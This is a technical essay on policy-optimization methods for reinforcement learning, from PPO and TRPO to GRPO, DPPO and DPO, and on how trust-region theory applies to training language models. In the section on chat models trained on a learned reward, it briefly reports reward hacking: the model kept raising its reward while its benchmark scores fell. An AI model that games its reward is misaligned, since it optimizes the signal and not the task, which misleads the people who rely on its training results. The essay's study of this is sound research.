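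*Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that PPO in its usual form loses the argument for guaranteed improvement. PPO's clipped objective is never higher than the unclipped surrogate, but the surrogate can be higher than the true reward. The clipped objective is therefore not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true reward, as TRPO's bound is.

### Does clipping keep the policy close?

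PPO's objective doesn't stop a policy from leaving the clipping range. For example, in a state where the old policy gives equal probability to two actions with advantages of +1 and −1, the objective rises until the better action has a probability of 60%, when the ratios of new to old probability are 1.2 and 0.8. After that it is flat, so a policy at 99% scores the same as one at 60%, even though its KL divergence from the old policy is 1.6 rather than 0.02.

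Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this in *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?*. The clipped objective either has the same single optimum as the unclipped one or has infinitely many optima, only one of which is inside the clipping range. They also pointed out that every ratio equals 1 at the start of an update, so clipping doesn't affect the first step, whose size depends on the learning rate and the gradient. If that step moves an action's ratio past the range in the favourable direction, the gradient for that action becomes zero and doesn't bring the ratio back. Gradients from other states can push it further, because one network produces the policy for all states.

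PPO can move the policy much further than TRPO, and how far it moves depends partly on tuning. *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used both methods to search for solar cell materials. Two versions of PPO had KL divergences between 0.03 and 0.37, with 40% to 64% of the ratios clipped, while TRPO stayed between 0.0038 and 0.0092, under its limit of 0.01. These results come from a single application.

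On simulated robots, Ilyas and colleagues found that TRPO kept the average KL divergence within its limit, but the largest was several orders of magnitude higher. TRPO therefore badly violated the theorem's condition on the largest KL, even though it was designed to respect it. PPO kept the average KL small, but its largest ratios repeatedly exceeded 1.2. A version with only PPO's core algorithm did not keep the average KL small, so they concluded that other parts of the program must have done so in the full version.

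That last result did not hold up. A later paper by the same team (Engstrom et al.) found that with well-tuned settings, the stripped-down version also kept the KL divergence small, though all the methods still broke the ratio limit. The team thanks a colleague for finding a bug in their first implementation, which may explain the change. The mathematical argument that clipping doesn't enforce a trust region still holds, but a well-chosen learning rate can keep PPO inside one.

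### How noisy are the gradients?

Both methods also assume that a batch of data gives a reasonable estimate of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by comparing estimates from about 2,000 state-action pairs, the usual number, with one from ten million. On Humanoid, a simulated human figure learning to walk, the usual estimates were often almost uncorrelated with the accurate one, even while the agent was improving, and they got worse as training went on. A later version of the paper, *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), used milder wording but still reported correlations that were sometimes zero or negative.

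The surrogate had a similar problem. Early in training, steps that raised the surrogate also raised the true reward, but later they often lowered the reward. With a million state-action pairs per update, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much better. Steps that raised PPO's surrogate still lowered the true reward, so more data alone would not have fixed PPO's problem.

These findings help explain why the policy must not move too far, but the theorem gives a different reason. Its bound assumes exact advantages and accounts only for the new policy visiting different states. In practice the advantages are poor estimates, so a short step also limits the damage from moving in a wrong direction. Agents can still improve because a very small positive correlation, repeated over hundreds of updates, may be enough.

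The value network is another component that helps for unclear reasons. In theory, it reduces gradient noise. Ilyas and colleagues found that its predictions were about 50% off on one task and it reduced the noise only slightly at the usual batch size. Yet agents trained without it earned just over a tenth as much reward.

### How much of PPO's lead came from its code?

The nine additions that Engstrom and colleagues found in the standard PPO program look like minor implementation details. The program rescales and clips the rewards, normalizes and clips the observations, limits changes in the value network's predictions, and caps the size of the gradient. It also sets the initial weights in a particular way, uses hyperbolic tangent as its activation function, and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training. None of this depends on ratio clipping, so TRPO could use nearly all of it.

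They tested all 16 combinations of the first four additions on Humanoid and a two-legged walker, and chose the best learning rate for each combination. Reward scaling, the initial weights and the falling learning rate each made a large difference. They then trained both algorithms with and without the code-level changes on three simulated robots, along with a version of PPO without clipping. The scores are average total rewards.

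| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the changes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with changes but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Earlier work compared standard PPO, which includes the code changes, with plain TRPO, which does not. In that comparison, PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When neither algorithm has the changes, PPO trails by 56 points on Walker2d and leads by only 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. When both have them, PPO leads by 242 on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, but TRPO leads by 224 on Humanoid. Most of the original gap therefore came from the code changes, and neither algorithm is better on all three robots.

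Engstrom and colleagues tuned TRPO more than PPO. They searched for the best combination of changes for TRPO and added a schedule for its KL limit, but ran PPO with its standard set. This extra tuning may partly explain TRPO's win on Humanoid. TRPO's best KL limits were also between 0.04 and 0.13, well above the original 0.01. The main result, that tuning of this kind can decide the ranking, still holds.

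The result without clipping is more surprising, because removing clipping was disastrous in the original PPO paper. The learning rate probably explains the difference. Schulman and colleagues kept their other settings fixed when they removed clipping, whereas Engstrom and colleagues retuned theirs and used learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's, plus a cap on the gradient. Clipping therefore seems to make larger learning rates safe, which is valuable to anyone who can't run a long search for good settings, but it isn't necessary for a high score.

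In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) tested more than 50 such choices by training over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They started from a setup that already worked, randomly varied related choices together, and reported roughly the result a user could expect after trying 20 configurations.

Research papers hardly mention some of the most important choices. Making the initial weights of the policy's last layer 100 times smaller, so that the agent's early actions barely depend on its observations, was enough alone to raise the score on Humanoid by 66%. Normalizing the observations was crucial on every robot except Hopper, and the discount factor and learning rate also mattered a lot. But PPO's clipping of the value network's predictions made results worse at every threshold, so at least one of the standard additions seems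 to have stayed in the code without helping.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also compared PPO's objective with five alternatives on five robots. PPO's did best on four and was among the best on the fifth. The plain policy gradient and another objective that does nothing to keep the new policy near the old one did worst on every robot. The researchers took this as evidence that some kind of trust region is crucial for learning from limited data. However, the starting setup was close to PPO's defaults, which may have given PPO an advantage, and the comparison didn't include TRPO. Adding an explicit KL penalty or limit to PPO brought no clear benefit on four of the five robots.

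### Why practitioners switched

Better tuning explains most of PPO's lead on the benchmarks, and that lead presumably attracted users. But tuning doesn't fully explain why people stayed with PPO after Engstrom and colleagues showed that TRPO could perform about as well. Andrychowicz and colleagues, who cite that result, still described PPO as probably the most common algorithm of its kind.

Later authors usually say that PPO replaced TRPO because it needs less computation. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024), for example, calls TRPO highly inefficient and hard to apply to large tasks. This looks exaggerated at the sizes TRPO's designers tested, since finding the update direction took only about as much work as computing a gradient, and PPO goes through each batch many times. But their largest network had 33,500 parameters. On a network with billions, TRPO's extra products with the Fisher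 matrix and repeated line-search checks would be much harder to fit into a training system built around ordinary gradients. None of the robot experiments measured this, so computation is a plausible explanation for large models but has little direct evidence.

Simplicity is a better supported explanation for why PPO replaced TRPO. Schulman and colleagues needed only a few lines of code to turn an ordinary policy gradient program into PPO, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also credits the ease of using it with standard optimizers. *Learning to Play* (2026) says PPO is still complicated to implement, as the nine additions suggest. But most of those additions are separate pieces that a programmer can copy or switch off, whereas an error in TRPO's conjugate gradient or line search affects every update.

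The PPO paper gives compatibility as another reason. TRPO doesn't work with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, or when the policy and the value estimate share parameters. With shared parameters, each update also has to improve the value estimate. TRPO's constrained problem has no term for that second goal, whereas PPO adds one to its loss. Sharing parameters was no advantage on small robots, where Andrychowicz and colleagues got better results from separate networks on four of the five. It matters more when the network is so large that a second copy would take a lot of memory and compute, so compatibility and simplicity together are probably the best explanation for PPO's lasting popularity.

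### Does PPO's success count for the theory?

A theorist can fairly reply that PPO grew out of TRPO's theory. The surrogate objective, the probability ratio and the aim of keeping the new policy close to the old one all came from TRPO, and Schulman and colleagues set out to imitate TRPO's steady improvement with a simpler optimizer. They chose clipping over a KL penalty because it scored better, which makes PPO a principled method with an ad hoc rule at its centre. The comparison of objectives by Andrychowicz and colleagues supports the view that the theory contributed, even though the constant in the bound was useless and the exact constraint could be replaced.

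Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, went further and argued that PPO has a guarantee of its own. They considered methods that choose the new policy by maximizing

expected advantage − drift,

where the drift is a cost of changing the policy. It must never be negative, and at the old policy both the drift and its slope must be zero. A method may also restrict the search to a neighbourhood of the old policy, as TRPO does. For every method in this family, they proved that the true reward never falls and that it converges to the best possible value.

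PPO belongs to the family because its objective equals the unclipped surrogate minus a penalty when the probability ratio overshoots the clipping range, here 0.8 to 1.2. With a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of +1, the surrogate is 1.3 and the penalty is 0.1, so PPO's objective is 1.2. The penalty is zero within the range, so it satisfies both conditions on a drift.

The best new policy under PPO's objective can be proved to be no worse than the old one. The objective scores a policy in each state by its expected advantage minus its drift, which is never negative. Keeping the old policy would score zero in every state, so the best new policy must score at least zero in each. Its expected advantage is therefore at least as large as its drift, and so is never negative. By Kakade and Langford's identity, a policy whose expected advantage is never negative cannot be worse than the old one, however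 far it has moved.

This is a valid theorem about an idealized PPO, but it assumes exact advantages and an update that finds the best policy in every state. Real agents, as *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) points out, approximate the objective with sample averages and improve it by gradient ascent. Under the theorem's assumptions, there is no reason to limit the step at all. The family also includes a drift of zero, which gives the classic method of switching fully to the action with the highest value. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that this method proved unstable with neural networks and sampled data. A guarantee that covers both methods can't explain why PPO is the stable one, although they suggest that PPO's performance follows directly from its theoretical properties.

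Their experiments don't close the gap. They tested four kinds of drift, none of which was PPO's clipping, on a game with five actions, a row of five states, and a five-by-five grid, with one random seed each. They also argue that the KL penalty Schulman and colleagues adjusted during training failed because the adjustment makes it jump, so it isn't a valid drift, whereas a fixed penalty is. But the adjusted penalty didn't really fail in the PPO paper. Its best score was 0.74, slightly above the best fixed penalty's 0.72, so the small difference goes against the theory.

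A theory of why PPO works would have to account for the noisy advantage estimates and the limited number of gradient steps, and theorists are still working on one. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026), which covers both clipping and a learned value network, appeared nine years after PPO.

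## Has trust-region theory paid off in training language models?

Developers carried PPO's clipping rule over from simulated robots to language models with few changes. In 2026 a group at Sea AI Lab and the National University of Singapore rederived TRPO's bound for language models and used it to design a replacement for clipping. Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), learned faster and more stably than the methods it was compared with in the group's own tests. But a heuristic method with no trust region has trained stably for 100,000 GPU-hours, and changing the number format can prevent much of the instability that DPPO is meant to fix.

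### How text differs from robot control

A walking robot's policy controls a few joints and receives a reward at every time step. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, most of which have probabilities close to zero. It usually receives a single reward, after an answer that may run to thousands of tokens. On a maths problem, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers don't discount this reward, so the discount factor γ is 1. The constant in TRPO's bound has (1 − γ)² in its denominator, so the constant becomes infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

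The training data also come from a slightly different policy from the one being trained. Developers use each large batch of generated answers for several updates, so the model has already changed by the later ones. They also use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. With the same parameters, the two programs should give the same probabilities, but they don't, because they round numbers differently. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced most of this mismatch to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008.

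Small errors multiply over a long answer. If the trainer gave every token a probability just 0.1% higher than the sampler did, an answer of 8,000 tokens would be about 3,000 times as likely under the trainer as under the sampler. Real errors partly cancel, but Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch still grew with answer length.

### GRPO and the biases in its normalization

PPO's value network is expensive to train for a language model, and its estimates are often noisy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without one. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest. As Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, writes it, the advantage of answer i is

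A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where R holds the rewards of the whole group. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so correct answers get +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so GRPO penalizes the sound steps in a wrong answer as much as the mistake. It then applies PPO's clipping to each token, divides each answer's total by its length, and averages over the group.

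In 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues analysed these two divisions and proposed Dr. GRPO, which omits both. Dividing by length spreads a wrong answer's penalty over its tokens. A penalty of −0.58 becomes −0.0058 per token in a 100-token answer and a tenth of that in a 1,000-token answer, so training favours longer wrong answers over shorter ones. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. The gap between the scores of a right and a wrong answer is 2 when half of the 16 answers are correct, but 4.1 when only one is.

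These biases follow from simple algebra, but they seem to do little harm in practice. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare design choices. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group, dividing by that of the whole batch, and not dividing at all gave similar results. They chose the batch version because it was theoretically sound and marginally better. When Qi and colleagues compared the original GRPO with several methods that lack its biases, GRPO scored slightly lower on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, and slightly higher on the 2025 one.

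### Why the ratio is a poor measure of change

GRPO kept PPO's clipping, and that is where trust-region theory has more to offer. The total variation between an old policy and a new one is

½ E[|r − 1|],

where r is the ratio of new to old probability and the average covers all the tokens the old policy might choose. PPO looks at |r − 1| for the one token that the sampler happened to choose. This is an estimate of total variation from a single sample, and it depends heavily on how likely the token was.

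*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two tokens. The first rises in probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio of its new probability to its old one is 100, far outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, even though its probability has changed by less than 0.01. The second falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, so PPO lets it fall further, even though its probability has changed 19 times as much.

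In practice the gradient for the rare token would vanish long before the token's probability reached 0.01, because PPO stops rewarding an increase once the probability passes 0.00012. At that pace the token would need 26 batches to become 100 times as likely, and the sampler would have to draw it in every one. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group at Fudan University, makes the same point with a less extreme token. At a probability of 0.08, that token can gain at most 0.016 per batch. Letting it gain 0.4 would require an upper limit of about 6 on the ratio, which a token that starts at 0.8 could never reach.

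Qi and colleagues tested whether this slows learning, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the clip for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made training substantially faster. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, raises only the upper limit, to 1.28, to help rare tokens become more common, but removing only the upper limit for rare tokens brought little gain. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but performance later fell as the model's choices became less varied. Removing both limits worked best.

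They also listed the tokens that GRPO clipped most often and described many of them, such as digits, "Wait" and "Since", as critical for reasoning. These lists are weaker evidence because they also contain "the", "in" and commas, as any list of frequent tokens would.

### From the new bound to DPPO

The derivation starts from an exact identity. Let μ be the policy that generated the answers, π the new policy, and r_t the ratio of their probabilities for token t. For answers of up to T tokens, the change in expected reward is

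E_μ[R · Σ_t (r_t − 1) · r_{t+1} r_{t+2} … r_T].

The surrogate objective replaces the product of the later ratios by 1. This causes an error only if the policies differ at one token and again at a later one, much as in TRPO's proof. Bounding the error gives

improvement ≥ surrogate − 2T(T − 1) · R_max · D²,

where R_max is the largest possible reward and D is the largest total variation at any token. A companion bound has the penalty 4R_max times the total variation summed over an average answer, which grows more slowly with length.

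Both bounds are finite without discounting, unlike TRPO's, but they are still far too strict to use. With answers of 8,000 tokens and a maximum reward of 1, the factor in front of D² is about 128 million. An update that raises the surrogate by 0.1 is then guaranteed to help only if D stays below 0.00003. DPPO allows shifts of 0.15 or 0.2, over 5,000 times as much. Under the companion bound, a single token per answer with a total variation of 0.15 already brings a penalty of 0.6. As with TRPO, the theorem helps in choosing what to measure but doesn't justify the limit that people use.

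DPPO maximizes

E_μ[Σ_t M_t r_t A_t],

where the mask M_t is 0 if two things are true: the divergence between the policies at that token exceeds a threshold, and the update would push the sampled token's probability further from its old value. Otherwise M_t is 1. With |r_t − 1| in place of the divergence, this is PPO.

Computing the full divergence would require storing around 100,000 probabilities for every token of every answer. Qi and colleagues' binary approximation therefore merges all the tokens except the sampled one into a single category. Total variation then becomes |μ(a) − π(a)|, the change in the sampled token's probability, which the program can compute from two numbers it already has. The approximation never exceeds the true value but can be much lower. If the sampled token's probability stays the same while two other tokens swap probabilities of 30% and 10%, the true total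 variation is 0.2 and the approximation gives 0. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens separately would catch most such changes, but it didn't noticeably improve training.

The table applies each rule to the two example tokens, assuming training pushes the rare token's probability up and the common token's down.

| Rule | Rare token, 0.0001 to 0.01 | Common token, 0.99 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ratios of 0.8 to 1.2 | Blocks further change | Allows it |
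| DPPO, total variation of 0.15 | Allows it | Blocks it |
| DPPO, total variation of 0.2 | Allows it | Allows it |
| DPPO, KL divergence of 0.05 | Allows it | Blocks it |

Four of the five larger runs with the total variation version of DPPO used a threshold of 0.2, which allows the change that the DPPO paper uses to show that PPO is too lenient. In those runs, the GRPO baseline blocked a token whose probability was falling once it had lost 20% of its old probability. DPPO blocked it once its probability had fallen by 0.2 in absolute terms, which is never sooner. When a token's probability was rising, DPPO was stricter only if the old probability was between about 0.74 and 0.8. Any advantage this version had must therefore come almost entirely from giving rare tokens more freedom, which addresses only half of the paper's original criticism of PPO.

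### How DPPO did in its designers' tests

Qi and colleagues ran a small test of stability on 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model is capable of solving every problem, a sound training method should bring its accuracy close to 100%, and a failure to do so must come from the method.

DPPO came close to a perfect score. With two methods that had no trust region, the mismatch between sampler and trainer grew until performance collapsed, even though the learning rate was very low. One was a plain policy gradient that weights each token by its ratio. The other was CISPO, which the AI company MiniMax introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). CISPO uses the same weights but caps them. With a cap of 3, a token with a ratio of 100 still contributes to the gradient, but with a weight of 3.

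A third failure is more informative. The method that collapsed, like many open-source programs, recomputed the old probabilities with the trainer and clipped relative to those, not to the probabilities the sampler used to choose the tokens. DPPO also collapsed when Qi and colleagues made only this change to it.

They then looked for the smallest intervention that would keep the plain policy gradient from collapsing. It was enough to block updates that penalized a token whose probability had already fallen by more than 0.5. Such updates never made up more than 0.5% of the total. Raising the threshold to 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. Removing the suspected updates did, which is good evidence that they caused it.

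The small test supports having a trust region and measuring it from the right policy, but it isn't evidence that total variation is a better measure than ratios. A token whose probability has fallen by more than 0.5 has a ratio below 0.5, so ordinary clipping would also have blocked it, provided the clipping used the sampler's probabilities. Qi and colleagues included GRPO with that kind of clipping as a baseline and don't list it among the methods that collapsed.

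The larger runs test that choice more directly, because every method in them used the sampler's probabilities. Qi and colleagues trained on about 13,000 maths problems in five settings. Four used versions of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which activates only a small part of its network for each token, and one used an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. In all five, DPPO learned faster and ended higher than GRPO with a raised upper limit. GRPO collapsed in one setting and CISPO in another. DPPO even beat baselines that used router replay, which forces the trainer to use the same experts as the sampler. In a separate check, every DPPO threshold they tried beat every GRPO clipping range they tried, so poor tuning of the upper limit doesn't explain the gap.

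Qi and colleagues also trained chat models on a learned reward, and there DPPO's efficiency had a drawback. After 150 steps, DPPO had reached a reward of 51 against GRPO's 37, and its model did better on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, with a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9% against 77.1%. The reward reached 70 by step 450, but later versions of the model scored lower on the benchmark, which the researchers call reward hacking. A trust region limits the size of each update but doesn't correct a faulty reward.

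### Stable training without a trust region

All of these results come from DPPO's designers, and the largest study of reinforcement learning methods for language models points in a different direction. Khatri and colleagues fitted each method's progress with the curve

R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R_C is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after an amount of computing C, and R_0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the method approaches, C_mid is the computing needed for half of the total gain, and B measures how steeply performance rises. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out, this separates a higher ceiling from faster progress, which people often confuse.

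In the ScaleRL paper's first comparison, on a model with 8 billion parameters, CISPO had a much higher performance ceiling than DAPO's clipping. The researchers then built CISPO into their ScaleRL recipe and trained a model with it for 100,000 GPU-hours without instability. Performance followed the course they had predicted from the first half of the run. CISPO never blocks an update for moving too far, so this result is hard to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' conclusion that a trust region is essential for stable training.

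CISPO's advantage also shrank in closer tests. When Khatri and colleagues replaced CISPO with DAPO's clipping in the finished recipe and changed nothing else, the model reached a similar ceiling but more slowly, with a B of 1.77 against 2.01. CISPO was also less sensitive to its settings. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer, a change unrelated to the update rule, had one of the largest effects in the study, raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The final layer produces the token probabilities, so greater precision there makes the sampler and the trainer agree more closely.

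In 2025, Qi and colleagues had found an even simpler remedy, which was to switch both programs to FP16, an older 16-bit format. FP16 keeps ten binary digits after the point and BF16 keeps seven, so FP16 is eight times as precise. The switch made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. On the same 1,460 problems, GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% or 84%, depending on the software, and then collapsed, while the best correction in BF16 reached 95%. In FP16, a plain policy gradient with importance weights and no trust region reached 99%, and the differences between algorithms became "almost indistinguishable".

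The same seven researchers wrote both papers. For DPPO's small test, they went back to BF16, explicitly to expose numerical instabilities. That is a legitimate way to stress a method, but FP16 was enough to make a trust region unnecessary on this task. The test therefore shows only that one was necessary there when the mismatch between sampler and trainer was large.

Better precision may not always be available. FP16 can't represent numbers above about 65,000, which could cause trouble in very large models, and developers who want more speed are moving to 8-bit formats, where the mismatch should be worse. Qi and colleagues argue that a method like DPPO will remain essential there. This is plausible, and the trust region would then be a safeguard against imprecise arithmetic. Reusing old answers for several updates also makes the policy drift, however precise the numbers are. Running DPPO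 inside the ScaleRL recipe would show how much it adds once the sampler and trainer mostly agree.

### Revisions and a rival's test

DPPO's designers were soon revising it. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, a team that includes two of the original researchers among its lead authors, object that the mask only discards gradients. Once a token has moved too far, nothing pulls it back. Their replacement multiplies a token's gradient by

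1 − (shift in probability)/δ

when the update would move the token further away, where δ is the threshold. With δ at 0.2, a shift of 0.1 halves the gradient and a shift of 0.3 reverses it at half strength. They also found that ordinary penalties on KL divergence or total variation can do worse, because the gradients of those penalties depend on the ratio again. Such penalties are closer to the original theory than a mask is, so a faithful translation of the bound can bring back the defect that the theory was supposed to remove.

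*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) identifies another remnant of PPO in DPPO. DPPO measures how far the whole distribution has moved, but it still uses only the sampled token to decide whether an update would move it further away. Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40% under the sampler and now have 80%, 12% and 8%. DPPO would treat raising the second token's probability as a move further away, because that probability is already above its old value. But the update would take most of the extra probability from the first token, which has risen too far, so the KL divergence would fall. The paper's mask uses the most likely tokens to compute whether an update would raise or lower the divergence. With the binary KL approximation, it reduces to DPPO's original rule.

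Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), outside researchers from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, also tested DPPO in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with many different rules. They were promoting their own method, so they had no reason to favour DPPO. The scores are averages over four maths and four programming benchmarks.

| Method | Maths | Code |
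|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| CISPO | 30.5 | 51.3 |
| DAPO | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| DPPO | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| "Atomic" total variation | 36.3 | 54.9 |
| "Atomic" KL divergence (their best) | 41.5 | 59.7 |

The maths results solidly support DPPO, which beat every older heuristic in the comparison by a clear margin. On code, it scored only 1.4 points above GRPO and slightly below DAPO. Work on DPPO concentrated on maths, so its lead may be smaller elsewhere.

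The "atomic" rules count only the sampled token's contribution to the divergence. For total variation, that contribution is exactly half of DPPO's binary estimate. Cai and colleagues used the same threshold for both, so their atomic total-variation rule is DPPO with the threshold doubled. That change alone moved the maths score by 2.7 points, more than the 2.5 points separating DPPO from their best method, so the maths results don't show that KL divergence is the better measure. On code, their lead of 5.9 points over DPPO is too large to dismiss in this way.

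Their best method also limits every token less tightly than PPO's clip does, and the difference is by far the largest for rare tokens. This fits with DPPO's thresholds, which suggested that the benefit comes from loosening the limit on rare tokens. CISPO removes that limit completely and did poorly here, so some limit still seems to help.

### Did the theory predict the failure?

Theorists had described half of the problem long before it affected language models. According to *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the analysis accompanying TRGPPO, a 2019 method, showed that ratio clipping restricts unlikely actions too much, and Truly PPO (2020) showed that limiting the ratio differs from limiting KL divergence. Both concerned ordinary control tasks, where the flaw mattered less because there were fewer actions. It became serious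 with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. This counts as a prediction from the theory that was later confirmed in a harder setting.

Trust-region theory doesn't seem to have guided the first fixes for clipping. MiniMax's engineers used controlled experiments to trace poor learning to clipping, and *MiniMax-M1* reports that their replacement, CISPO, matched DAPO in half as many training steps. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that DAPO and CISPO had correctly identified the symptom. For rare tokens, DPPO's theory explained a failure that practitioners had already found and partly fixed.

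The theory gave better guidance on which policy to measure changes from. TRPO's bound has always compared the new policy with the one that generated the data. When the sampler and trainer assign different probabilities, the comparison should therefore use the sampler's, but common software used the trainer's. The theory implied that this widespread practice was wrong, and a controlled experiment confirmed it in a setting with a large mismatch. The correction also reduces training computation by about 25%, because the trainer no longer has to recompute the old probabilities. An engineer could have found the correction by trial and error, but the bound gave a reason to try it.

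Trust-region theory offers little guidance on which divergence to use. Cai and colleagues proved that a family of divergences gives the same kind of guarantee, and for very small steps the smooth ones are interchangeable apart from a scale factor. Real updates are much larger, and at that size the resulting rules differ a great deal. Wu and colleagues, for instance, limit a standard estimate of KL divergence, r − 1 − ln r. If the lower limit on the ratio r is 0.8, the upper limit is about 1.23 for every token, however rare. This gives a principled basis for a rule very close to DAPO's heuristic, but the rule would still clip the token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. DPPO, which is also based on trust-region theory, would let that token through.

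## What does the derivation of DPO establish, and where do its assumptions fail?

PPO and its successors need a reward signal and a steady supply of newly generated answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to train a language model on a fixed set of preference pairs without either. The method, DPO, is clearly principled, because its whole loss follows from the RLHF objective by a few lines of algebra. The algebra is correct, but its result holds only at the exact minimum of the loss and when the data cover every answer. Real training runs don't meet those conditions, which leads to DPO's best-known failures.

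### From reward to loss

The starting point is the usual RLHF objective, reward minus a KL penalty. Its best policy, with the normalizing constant written out, is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers. To see why nothing can beat this policy, substitute it into the objective, which for each prompt becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

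Only the last term depends on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Z is infeasible to compute for a language model, so DPO solves for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Any policy therefore determines the reward for which it would be the best policy, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt.

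The next step connects rewards to human choices. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every answer a score and assumes that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^{−t}).

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π* and maximizing the probability of the choices people actually made gives DPO's loss:

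−E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))],

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.

In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0 and a β of 0.5, the best policy moved two equally likely answers to 88% and 12%. The two β log terms are then 0.28 and −0.72. Adding β log Z, which is 0.72, to each gives back the rewards of 1 and 0, but the difference between them is 1 with or without it. If people choose the better answer 73% of the time, as Bradley-Terry predicts for a reward difference of 1, DPO's loss is lowest at the policy that RLHF aims for.

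Each training step pushes up the log-probability of the preferred answer and pushes down that of the rejected one. The push is proportional to σ of the negated gap, so it fades as the model learns to rank the pair correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

### What the theorem covers

Rafailov and colleagues proved that two rewards lead to the same preferences and the same best policy if their difference depends only on the prompt. They also proved that every reward is equivalent, in this sense, to one of the form β log(π/π_ref). Training the policy directly therefore doesn't rule out any reward that a separate reward model could represent, up to this equivalence.

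Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy whenever RLHF fits its reward with the Bradley-Terry model and a best-fitting reward exists. This holds even if people's preferences don't follow the model, in which case both methods get them wrong in the same way.

The equivalence does depend on several other conditions.

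| Condition | What happens in practice |
|---|---|
| The pairs cover every answer the policy could give | A dataset contains a tiny fraction of possible answers |
| The best-fitting reward is finite | A pair often has a single label, so one answer always wins |
| The policy can represent any distribution over answers | All answers share one network's parameters |
| Training reaches the minimum of the loss | Developers stop early |

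DPO's recipe also assumes that the preference pairs come from the reference model. In the original paper, the pairs for the summarization test came from a different, similarly trained model, and those for the dialogue test came from an unknown model. The paper's cleanest test used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO got more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward. This result supports the derivation in a small setting.

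### When one answer always wins

Suppose everyone prefers one answer to another. Under Bradley-Terry, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap, so the best policy gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the KL coefficient β is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out that the KL penalty therefore gets weaker as preferences get more consistent.

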